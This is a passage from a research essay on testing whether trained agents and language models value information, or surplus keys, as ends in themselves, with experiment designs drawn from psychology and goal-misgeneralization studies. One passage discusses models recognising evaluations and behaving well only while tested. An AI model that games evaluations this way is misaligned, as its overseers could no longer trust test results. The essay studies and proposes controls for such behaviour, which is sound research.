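The comparison is weaker on where the tendency is stored. Animals do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. Evolution can give them some fixed instincts, but where they must learn for themselves, it can only shape how they learn and what they find rewarding. In the experiments of Singh and Zheng, the agents inherited no learned behaviour, so the outer search could pass on what it had found only through the reward function. It could make each new agent explore usefully only by giving it a taste for novelty or for opening boxes.

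Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning carries the policy's weights over from one task to the next, so training can strengthen good searching behaviour directly, without first creating a desire that leads each new agent to discover it. Once its weights are frozen, the network usually has no equivalent of the dopamine signal that responded to both water and information in the monkeys.

Zheng and colleagues compared new agents trained on the learned reward function with a network meta-trained in the way that Duan and Wang introduced. The meta-trained network did better because it could already navigate and search, though the new agents eventually came close to its performance. When the experimenters reversed the controls, swapping left with right and up with down, the meta-trained network did poorly, but new agents could still learn from the same reward function. Zheng and colleagues describe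 this as the difference between knowledge of how to behave and knowledge of what to strive for.

On that description, ordinary meta-training produces something more like a skill than a desire. But reversing the controls does not fairly test what the network was pursuing, because an agent that strongly wanted to find the goal would also go the wrong way if it had never learned to cope with such a change.

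A meta-trained network might also develop something like a reward function internally. Zheng and colleagues describe their system as a special case of the method of Duan and Wang, in which the designers have divided the parameters into a policy and a reward function. Ordinary training does not require this division, but a network could still learn something equivalent and use it to guide its behavior within a task. We cannot tell from the animal evidence how often that happens. That evidence is more relevant to artificial agents that keep learning throughout their lives from a reward function shaped by an outer search, since those agents do have a place where a taste for information could be stored.

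## Which experiments can tell the motives apart?

Agents with different motives can behave identically in training, so experimenters have to test them where the motives lead to different choices. Five versions of the two-door task do this:

- **Equal doors.** Both doors pay +1.
- **Noise.** The doors pay +1 and −1, but the hint names the correct door only half the time.
- **Late hint.** The agent can buy the hint only after making a final choice of door, and the experimenter hides the reward.
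- **Rising price.** The task is the original one, but the hint gets more expensive.
- **Window.** Both doors pay +1 and the hint button is dead. The agent can get the same hint by walking to a window, which it has never had to do before.

The entries below are the highest prices each agent would pay.

| Motive | Equal doors | Noise | Late hint | Rising price | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
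| Instrumental | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Terminal | 0.39β | 0 | 0.39β | 0.7 + 0.39β | 0.39β |
| Habit | keeps paying | keeps paying | pays if the situation looks familiar | no clear limit | 0 |
| Mistaken expectation | up to 0.7 until it learns | up to 0.7 until it learns | 0 | whatever it thinks the hint is worth | up to 0.7 until it learns |

An agent that values information only as a means to reward gains nothing from a hint if all the doors lead to the same reward, if the hint is random noise and each door remains equally likely to be the best, or if the hint arrives too late to act on.

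An agent that values information for its own sake also assigns a value of β to each bit it learns about the ball. As in training, this preference may not show in its behavior if it values bits from every source equally and the reward reveals the ball anyway, so the experimenter hides the reward in the late-hint version. The rising price is a weak test for the same reason, because an agent that values every source equally stops at 0.7 rather than the 0.7 + 0.39β in the table.

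A hint that names a random door gives the agent no information about the ball, but the agent still learns which door was named. An agent that was curious about everything might give up reward to learn that. A hint that always names the left door avoids this problem because the agent knows in advance what it will see.

An agent acting from habit responds to the button, so it will pay for noise as readily as for a real hint and has no reason to try the window. An agent with a mistaken expectation will pay up to the reward it expects to gain from the hint. If it believes the doors still differ when they are equal, it will pay up to 0.7 at either the button or the window. But it should refuse a late hint, provided it understands that its choice is final, because it could not use the answer even if the doors did differ.

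Mistakes should fade with evidence, though this can take a while. As Binz and colleagues explain, training on many tasks pushes a network towards Bayesian inference, with the training tasks as its prior. Suppose the doors were equal in 1% of training blocks, and the agent now starts such a block without being told. If it buys and follows every hint, it wins every round, whereas it would win only 85% of rounds if the doors differed. Each win therefore multiplies the odds that the doors are equal by 1/0.85. At a price of 0.1, an ideal learner would buy 40 useless hints before stopping. If training never included equal doors, its prior for them would be zero and it would never stop buying hints.

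Paying for the hint when the doors are equal rules out only the instrumental agent. The evidence points to a terminal value if the agent also pays for the hint after its choice is final, refuses noise, and goes to the window when the button fails.

### Hints of different accuracy

Varying the accuracy of the hint gives a finer test. Suppose three agents will all pay up to 0.10 for an 85% accurate hint when the doors are equal. One has a β of 0.256. Another thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that the doors differ, so it expects the hint to bring 0.7/7 = 0.10 in reward. The third has a habit of pressing the button whenever the price is 0.10 or less. If all three know how accurate the hint is, their price limits come apart:

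| Accuracy | Information (bits) | Terminal | Mistaken expectation | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

When the doors differ, a hint that is right with probability $a$ is worth $2a-1$ in reward, so the most reward the mistaken agent will give up for it rises linearly with $a$. The information in the hint rises slowly at first and then steeply. Offering hints at only one accuracy, for one fixed amount of reward, could not have told these agents apart.

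### Checking that the information is useless

All these tests depend on the hint being useless, and an experimenter can easily overlook some way in which it helps. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for checking this with a causal diagram. For the original task, we draw arrows from the ball's position to the hint and to the reward, and another from the agent's choice of door to the reward. An arrow from the hint to that choice shows that the agent sees the hint before choosing.

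By the d-separation criterion, an observation can have value only if some path connects it to the reward and nothing else the agent observes blocks that path. In the original task, the path runs from the hint back to the ball and on to the reward. If the agent has already seen the ball, this blocks the path. Making the doors equal removes the arrow from the ball to the reward, and replacing the hint with noise removes the arrow from the ball to the hint. Either change leaves the hint with no value, however large or small the rewards are.

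Everitt and colleagues also prove the converse, that if an open path exists, some choice of rewards and probabilities gives the observation value. But not every choice does. For example, when the ball is behind the left door 90% of the time, the hint has no value, even though the diagram is the same as in the original task. We can therefore use the diagram alone to show that information is useless, but we need the formula for the value of information to show that it is useful.

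The method is most helpful for finding indirect ways that the hint could affect reward. Suppose the doors are equal in this round but differ in the next, and the ball stays where it is. The hint then has a path to the next round's reward, so a purely instrumental agent should buy it. For an agent with memory, the diagram has to include every round until the program clears the memory. The theorem covers only one decision at a time, so the experimenter has to treat the agent's later choices as fixed.

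### Devaluing the reward and devaluing the answer

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit. They use a method called outcome devaluation. In the version that *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* describes, rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then gave them an hour of free access to one of the two, so that they would want less of it, and tested them for ten minutes with both levers. They scored the rats by

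$$\frac{\text{presses for the valued food} - \text{presses for the devalued food}}{\text{all presses}}.$$

A rat that pressed 60 times for the valued food and 20 times for the other would score 0.5, and a rat with no preference would score zero.

Neither lever delivered anything during the test, because rats that were pressing out of habit could otherwise have learned from the unwanted food to stop. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats with an acquired aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less once pellets arrived again. By contrast, the rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* cut back on the devalued action before it had delivered anything, so they must have been using what they knew about its outcome.

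Experimenters also have to check that the treatment worked and had no other effect on behaviour. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less, so the food had lost its appeal even though their pressing didn't show it. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, some rats received the drug used to create the aversion, but not paired with the drink. They pressed as much as before, so the drug alone had not suppressed their behaviour.

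Making the doors equal devalues the reward that the hint leads to, but not the information itself. An agent that keeps buying the hint may therefore be acting from habit, or it may want the information. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs to devalue the information too, by showing the agent where the ball is before offering the hint, much as the rats ate before their test. If the agent still buys the hint, habit should be the only remaining explanation.

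We can also copy the precaution of delivering nothing during the test. The agent should first play rounds without a hint button, where it learns that the doors are equal. When the button appears, the agent's first choice of whether to buy a hint shows if it can connect the two facts before it has experienced useless hints. The experimenter should clear the agent's memory and repeat the lesson before each test.

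### Changing how many choices remain

Information also becomes useless when the agent has no later choice to improve. The psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues used this in their 2014 horizon task. People choose between two slot machines whose payoffs, in points, vary around unknown averages. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* gives the standard deviation as 8 points. The first four choices are forced, and in some games the player must pick one machine once and the other three times. The player then has either one free choice or six.

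Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, concentrated on the first free choice. After that, people mostly play the machine that seems better, so they also learn more about it, and it becomes hard to tell whether they are choosing for the points or for the information. Leaving out a term for favouring the left or right side, their model is

$$P(\text{lesser-known machine}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta R + A)/\sigma}}.$$

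$\Delta R$ is how many more points the player expects from the lesser-known machine, $A$ is a bonus for information, and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the player's choices. When the machines seem equally good, a player with no information bonus ($A = 0$) chooses each machine half the time, however large $\sigma$ is. So randomness alone can't produce a preference for the lesser-known machine.

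Researchers who study exploration usually want to know how much $A$ rises when more choices remain. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, for example, uses games with one free choice as a baseline to account for any general liking or disliking of the unknown. The baseline matters for our question because it measures how many points players would give up for information they cannot use.

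Optimism can look the same as a taste for information. Suppose a player expects 60 points from any new machine and weights this expectation as much as one observed payoff. If both machines have averaged 50, the player's estimate is (60 + 50)/2 = 55 for the machine seen once and (60 + 150)/4 = 52.5 for the machine seen three times. The player will prefer the lesser-known machine even with no taste for information. When Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, the bonus fell by about 4.8 points in games with six choices left. There was weak evidence of a fall with one choice left, but they could not separate it from a change in what the players expected of new machines.

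One suggested control is to use more forced choices, which would reduce the influence of the player's initial expectation. Another would be to reveal both machines' payoffs after the last choice. The player would then learn the same amount whichever machine they picked, so any remaining preference for the lesser-known machine could not come from wanting the information.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

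*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a more general way to find out why an agent does something. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

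This definition of intention also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Showing that an agent intends to get information therefore does not show that it wants the information for its own sake. To test that, we also have to guarantee the reward that the information leads to and see whether the agent still seeks the information.

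Suppose an agent in the two-door task has a β of 0.256, the hint's price is 0.05, and the experimenter hides the rewards so that opening a door doesn't reveal the ball. The hint is worth 0.7 in reward and 0.1 as information, so the agent gains 0.75 by buying it. If the experimenter guarantees the reward that following the hint would bring, the agent still gains 0.05 by buying the hint for its information. If the experimenter instead guarantees only the knowledge, by revealing the hint after the agent has chosen a door, the agent still buys the hint for the reward. It stops buying only if the experimenter guarantees both, whereas an instrumental agent stops once the reward is guaranteed.

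The test has to use a low price. At a price of 0.75, the same agent gains only 0.05 from buying. Guaranteeing the reward would then make it stop buying, so it would appear to value information only as a means to reward.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's responses to such guarantees reveal its intentions if the agent always behaves optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models may not meet these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. Changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome may change several other things as well.

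### Scoring rival descriptions

The tests so far compare one condition with another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to combine them into a score for each possible motive. Their measure takes a candidate utility function and asks how much better than chance it predicts the agent's choices. For a single decision with $n$ options, it is

$$\max_\kappa \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\kappa(\text{choice})\big] - \log\frac{1}{n},$$

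where $\pi_\kappa$ chooses options with probabilities proportional to $e^{\kappa U}$, and $U$ is an option's expected utility. A large $\kappa$ describes an agent that nearly always picks the best option, and $\kappa = 0$ describes one that picks at random. Taking the best-fitting $\kappa$ means that an agent can have a goal without being very good at achieving it. In their example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

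We can apply this to an agent that faces three kinds of round equally often: the original doors with a hint priced at 0.1, equal doors with a hint priced at 0.05, and a noise hint priced at 0.05. Suppose the agent always buys the hint in the first two kinds of round and never buys the noise hint.

| Candidate utility function | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Reward plus 0.5 for each bit about the ball | 0.69 |
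| Reward alone | 0.22 |
| A fixed liking for pressing the button | 0.06 |

Reward alone predicts the agent's purchases with the original doors but not with equal doors. A fixed liking for the button can't explain why the agent refuses noise.

The experiment needs a mixture of rounds. An agent that minimizes a utility function scores as high for it as one that maximizes it, because both are easy to predict. If the experiment included only equal doors, a desire for less reward would explain the purchases as well as a desire for information would. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If an agent's actions affect its target only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. When a hint is free, taking it affects reward only through what the agent learns, so even an agent that values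 information only as a means to reward would score at least as high for knowledge as for reward.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The scores do depend on the experimenter's choices, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that using different variables or situations can change the scores greatly. But finding which of four descriptions best predicts an agent's choices in new rounds is less ambitious than measuring how goal-directed the agent is. Experimenters can limit their influence by choosing the rounds and the candidate descriptions before they see any results.

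### Other explanations and their controls

An agent that chooses partly at random will buy some useless hints. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes this randomness as noise added to the value of each option. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, an instrumental agent will buy a useless hint at a price of 0.05 in about 38% of rounds. The control is a dummy button that has the same price and does nothing. The instrumental agent presses both buttons equally often, while an agent with a β of 0.256 presses the hint button 62% of the time and the dummy 38%. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 32 offers of each button, while detecting the same β from rewards in training takes about 48,000 rounds.

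An agent may also fail to notice that the doors are now equal, in which case it will pay 0.05 to switch when the hint names the other door. But an agent that knows the doors are equal may still not work out that this makes the hint useless. To test for that, the experimenter can sell insurance that turns a loss of 1 into 0. The insurance provides no information and is useful only when the doors differ. If an agent buys both the hint and the insurance when the doors are equal, it probably can't draw the inference. If it refuses the insurance but still buys the hint, a failure to draw the inference doesn't explain the purchase.

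With language models, the wording of a prompt, or even the listing of a search tool, may suggest that the user wants the model to ask questions or search. One control is to add a second tool that returns nothing relevant but has an equally long and inviting description, and to count only how much more the model uses the informative tool. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several wordings and, in some of them, tell the model that it may answer immediately. Every version of the prompt should mention the same subjects and change only the fact under test, to avoid the problem in the C-4 example.

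A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with unintended goals might behave well in an evaluation because doing so is useful to it. A model that suspects a test of wasteful searching could stop searching during it. The best control is to hide the useless information in ordinary work, for example by providing a database for a question the user has already settled, and to compare how much the model searches there and in an obvious test. If it searches much less in the obvious test, the experimenter shouldn't rely on that test. Small networks trained from scratch on two-door tasks have no concept of a test, which is a good reason to begin with them.

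### Looking inside the network

Examining an agent's internal representations could help most in telling a terminal value from a mistaken expectation, because the two differ in what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The best type of classifier identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were.

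In the two-door task, experimenters could use a probe to test whether the agent represents the doors as equal. If the result suggests that it does, and the agent still buys the hint, a mistaken belief about the doors becomes a less likely explanation. They should train the probe on rounds without hints, so it doesn't just learn to predict purchases.

A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. To show that the network uses the information, experimenters would have to alter the representation and see whether the agent's purchases change. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer at the positions they had probed, the model's choices did not change. They got an effect only by replacing the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. For now, evidence from probes can support a behavioural result but not replace it.

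### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established procedure. It is for small networks with memory, and its numbers are starting points.

1. **Training.** Train at least 20 networks from different random starts on extrinsic reward alone. Vary the stakes, the price between 0 and 1, and the accuracy of the hint between 60% and 100%, and display all three. A sign shows whether the doors are equal. In rounds with equal doors, never offer a hint or insurance, but do let the agent pay 0.05 to switch doors, so that it can learn that switching is pointless. The networks thus learn what hints do and what equal doors mean, but never meet the two together.
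2. **Comparison networks.** As a positive control, train other networks on the same rounds plus some that offer hints with equal doors, and add a bonus of 0.256 for each bit a hint reveals about the ball. This is an intrinsic reward, so these networks show only whether the test can detect a taste for information that is known to be there. The bonus must not be one that cancels out by the end of the block. Train a further group on the same extended set of rounds without the bonus to show what an instrumental agent does. A simple program that always presses the button can stand in for habit.
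3. **Comprehension checks.** Freeze the weights. With doors that differ, each network should buy cheap hints, pay more for accurate ones, buy insurance when it has no hint, and use the window after a few free looks through it. With equal doors, it should refuse to pay to switch or to buy insurance. Report how many networks fail, and analyse them separately.
4. **Tests.** Clear the memory before each condition. Run the five versions of the task, with the dummy button as a control, and a version with equal doors in which the agent has already seen the ball. Record the first purchase, then continue for at least 50 rounds to see whether purchases decline.
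5. **Analysis.** For rounds with equal doors, fit

$$P(\text{buy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h + m(2a-1) + \beta I(a) - p)/\sigma}},$$

where $p$ is the price, $a$ is the accuracy of the hint and $I(a)$ is its information in bits. The habit term $h$ does not depend on accuracy, and $m$ is the reward the agent mistakenly thinks is at stake. Test the fitted model on rounds that the experimenters kept out of the fit.

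The whole experiment should then be repeated with hints offered in a small share of the equal-door training rounds. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why the share matters in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A proxy goal usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. If situations where the two lead to different behaviour are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the proxy still earns nearly the maximum reward in training. They prove that this can't happen under an idealised form of training in which an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the maximum reward. Even then, a taste for information could survive if it never reduced the agent's reward by more than the small shortfall that training tolerates.

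| Hypothesis | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Instrumental | The network passes the checks and buys useless hints no more often than it presses the dummy, while the test detects the taste in the positive control. |
| Terminal | The network pays with equal doors and after a final choice, and pays more for hints with more bits. It goes to the window, but refuses noise and answers it already has. |
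| Habit | The network pays about as much for noise or a known answer as for a real hint, and ignores the window. |
| Mistaken expectation | The network pays to switch between equal doors, or its price limit rises in line with $2a-1$. It refuses late hints, and its purchases decline with evidence. |

Different networks may give different results, so the experimenters should report how many fit each description, rather than an average that might fit none of them. A null result only puts an upper limit on β. If the lowest price is 0.05 and the hint is 85% accurate, a network that chooses deterministically will not reveal any β below about 0.13. A perfectly accurate hint offered for 0.01 would lower that limit to 0.01.

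## Do agents keep pursuing other things that were useful in training?

Researchers have tested whether agents keep collecting useful objects after the objects stop being useful. Of these objects, keys are the closest analogue to information, because both are useful only for what they let an agent do.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on their version of a task that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. When it reaches a key, the key goes into its inventory. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

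We can work out what a key is worth in the same way as a hint. An agent with $n$ keys in its inventory and $m$ chests left can open as many chests as the smaller of the two numbers, so one more key adds

$$\min(n+1,\,m) - \min(n,\,m),$$

which is 1 if the agent has fewer keys than there are chests left, and 0 otherwise. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth 1. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, for example, the agent has no use for a sixth key.

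The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It also earned much less reward than in training. Occasionally it got distracted by the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them instead of opening chests.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and the two went together in training. This is a version of the argument that denser signals become goals. It fits early training, when an unskilled agent probably picked up keys it never used. But a skilled agent that used every key would have collected one key for each chest it opened, so it got keys sooner than reward but not more often. A simpler explanation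 is that keys were scarcer than chests in the training mazes, so an agent could do nearly as well as possible by concentrating on finding keys and opening chests as it came across them.

### A goal, a habit or a failure to count?

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned a simple objective, which was to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour equally well, but say a plausible one is enough for their purposes. That is reasonable for showing that an agent can competently do the wrong thing. To show that the agent valued keys for their own sake, we would have to rule out the other explanations that apply to a useless hint.

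The agent's attempts to reach the keys in its own inventory look more like a habit than a desire for keys. An agent that wanted keys would gain nothing by chasing those it already had, just as one that wanted to know where the ball was would gain nothing from a repeated hint. This suggests that the picture of a key triggered the approach. However, the agent did this only occasionally, and it may have mistaken the keys in its inventory for keys in the maze. In training it could usually use a key soon after finding it, so it would seldom have seen several in the inventory display.

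The agent may also have failed to work out that it had enough keys, which required comparing the keys in its inventory with the chests left in the maze. It had no reason to learn this comparison in training, because there was always a chest for every key. It also couldn't learn from experience during the test, because its weights were frozen and it had no memory. So, as with useless hints, collecting many useless keys is no better evidence that the agent wants them than collecting the first.

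It is also unclear how much reward the agent gave up to collect the extra keys. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of all later reward by only about 2%, and delay alone can hardly explain a large fall in reward. The agent probably left chests unopened, unless the test mazes had fewer that it could open. Langosco and colleagues plot the reward but do not count the extra keys, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from collecting them rather than from getting stuck or lost.

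Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to prove that such an agent acts on a mistaken expectation. They trained their agents with two linked networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin in the training levels was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. After training, the critic predicted high reward near that wall whether or not the coin was there. But when the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, leaving the place where the critic predicted the most reward. The actor did not follow the critic's prediction, which was the only explicit forecast of reward in the system. So even if a critic predicted too much reward from surplus keys, that would not show that the actor collected them because of this prediction.

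The paper includes a formal test for whether a policy has a goal. The test compares how probable the policy's path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a simple grid, the test correctly classified paths as goal-directed when they led reliably to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to the keys agent, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

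A more practical test would change the mazes. If the agent wants keys, it should go and get a key of an unfamiliar colour even though it learns nothing new from it, provided it has had a chance to see that such keys open chests. It should ignore a picture of a key, which it can't pick up. When it can reach either a chest or a surplus key but not both, it should choose the key, in mazes where its other choices show that it can tell the key is surplus.

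*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar failure with shields. Agents had to collect apples in a world with monsters, and they could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were usually still around. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless. The 25-step agent then collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent, because it had encountered situations without monsters in training.

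### How many mazes with surplus keys does training need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this question more systematically in 2025. They call each maze layout a level and classify levels by comparing the true goal with a proxy, here a goal that also rewards collecting keys. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy has

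$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi) > C,$$

where $V$ is the expected true reward in that level. Only distinguishing levels give training a reason to discourage the proxy.

The same definition applies to hints. Suppose both doors give +1 reward and the proxy is reward plus 0.5 for each bit the hint provides about the ball. If taking the hint reduces reward by 0.1, the best policy for the proxy takes it and earns 0.1 less than it could, so the round is distinguishing for any margin below 0.1. If taking the hint doesn't reduce reward, the round is non-distinguishing. Training on any number of useless hints that don't reduce reward would therefore do nothing to discourage a preference for them.

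Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the keys task on a 13-by-13 grid. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and the researchers varied the share that had ten keys and three chests. They tested the agents on levels of the second kind. This division of levels is only approximate, because an agent that pursues keys will collect them earlier than is best even when there are only three, and surplus keys sometimes lie on the way to a chest.

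With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept putting keys before chests until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys. This may be partly because collecting surplus keys loses little reward. If an agent that could already open all three chests first spends 42 steps on the other seven keys, discounting reduces its reward by about 4%. When only 1% of levels have surplus keys, the average loss is 0.04%, unless the agent also runs out of time. But the small loss can't be the whole explanation, because training also needed about 10% in a version of the cheese maze, where an agent that went to the corner missed its reward altogether. In another task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough, and Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The necessary share depends on the task, so we can't use 10%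 as an estimate for useless hints.

The alternative methods approximate the idealised adversary by looking for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible. The simpler method stores these levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving a key. In the main experiments these changes could not alter the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could produce new levels with surplus keys only by editing levels that already had them.

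To calculate regret exactly, the researchers used a program that compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. With exact regret, ACCEL produced agents that handled surplus keys correctly at every positive share of surplus-key levels tested, down to 0.001%. Another version of ACCEL, which could swap the numbers of keys and chests when it changed a level, did not need any surplus-key levels in the original mixture.

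In most real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on the keys task than ordinary training. Chests are rare in levels with surplus keys, so an agent seldom earns a high reward there by chance. If it has always wasted its time on keys, its best result is also poor, so the estimated regret is small. The method then seldom selects the levels that would have corrected the agent.

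An efficient agent never needs more than three keys in the test levels. Methods that earned more reward produced agents with fewer keys in their inventory on average. This supports the view that the unsuccessful agents were collecting keys and not just wandering about.

These experiments rule out the explanation that the original agent's kind of network cannot compare keys with chests, since networks of nearly the same design, also without memory, can learn to leave surplus keys alone. The original agent may still never have learned to make this comparison. Training on levels with surplus keys could have taught an agent to recognise when it has enough, or it could have removed a desire for keys that the agent would otherwise have had. Both would produce the same improvement.

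### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues, whose probes of GPT-OSS-20B came up earlier, also tested how that model treats a key it does not need. They showed it the whole grid as text and prompted it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In some grids, the model had to get a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In others, they removed the door but left the key. They also used grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, and compared these with identical grids without the key.

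| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key and door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The 75% is less striking given that fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal and about half of all random moves on an open grid would bring the model closer to the key anyway. The share expected by chance could be even higher if the key lay in the opposite direction from the goal. A comparison with the same grids without a key would show how many of these moves the key caused.

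On the two-path grids, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time, compared with half if it had chosen evenly between the paths. Picking up the key did not lengthen its route, so the result shows at most a mild preference between equally good options. The model might also have favoured that path when there was no key on it, but the paper does not report how often it took the path in that case. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference of about four percentage points in how often the model reached the goal could easily be due to chance.

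Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instructions do not always override this association. The prompt may also have encouraged the association. It included the rules that keys unlock doors and that the model must pick up the key before opening a door, along with an example grid containing both. The model was also running at low reasoning effort and could easily have misapplied the instructions to a grid without a door. Replacing the key with an object that has no such associations, but describing it at similar length, would help separate these explanations.

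Unlike the agents in the mazes, GPT-OSS-20B was only prompted to do this task, not trained on it or rewarded for reaching the goal. We don't know whether its earlier training ever rewarded it for picking up keys. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can be drawn to a useless object, but not that reward for success turned a useful object into a goal.

The model could also see the whole grid, so it had nothing to find out. Arghal and colleagues had first tried hiding distant squares until the model came near them. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, went back over the same ground and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends. A model learns nothing about the grid by returning to squares it has already seen, so this backtracking is not evidence of curiosity.

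### How keys differ from information

Surplus keys stay in the maze and look just like useful ones, so an agent that values keys can collect ten of them and gain something from each. Information, however, stops being new once the agent has learned it. After a perfectly accurate hint about the ball, an agent that values information about the ball should stop seeking it until the next round. It needs new questions to keep seeking information.

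A key also opens only one chest, while an agent can use the same fact many times. If the ball stays behind the same door for 50 rounds, one accurate hint is enough for all of them.

Surplus keys are also easier to identify than uninformative hints. Experimenters can find out exactly how many keys are surplus by counting the keys in the inventory and the chests in the maze. To judge whether a hint is informative, they have to know what the agent has learned and still remembers, since an agent that buys the same hint twice may have forgotten it.

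Finally, keys look alike, so a network can learn to approach that shape without representing what keys are for. The keys experiments are therefore better evidence about agents that always get information from the same button than about agents that must find it differently in each task.

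## Do meta-trained agents keep exploring when it stops paying?

Information stops being useful when an agent has no time left to act on it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) calculated how long an agent must live for exploration to be worthwhile, then trained networks to see whether they would explore under the same conditions. The networks had memory and learned from reward over many tasks, as in Duan and Wang's method. Other researchers have since studied agents that know how much time they have.

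### A safe arm and a risky arm

The task is a bandit with two arms and a fixed number of pulls, $T$, which Lange and Sprekeler call the agent's lifetime. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm has a mean reward $\mu$, drawn at the start of each task from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull of the risky arm gives $\mu$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The risky arm is usually the worse choice, but if $\sigma_p$ is large it is sometimes much better.

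The agent's plan is to pull the risky arm $n$ times, estimate its mean, and then stay with whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big( -n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\big] \Big),$$

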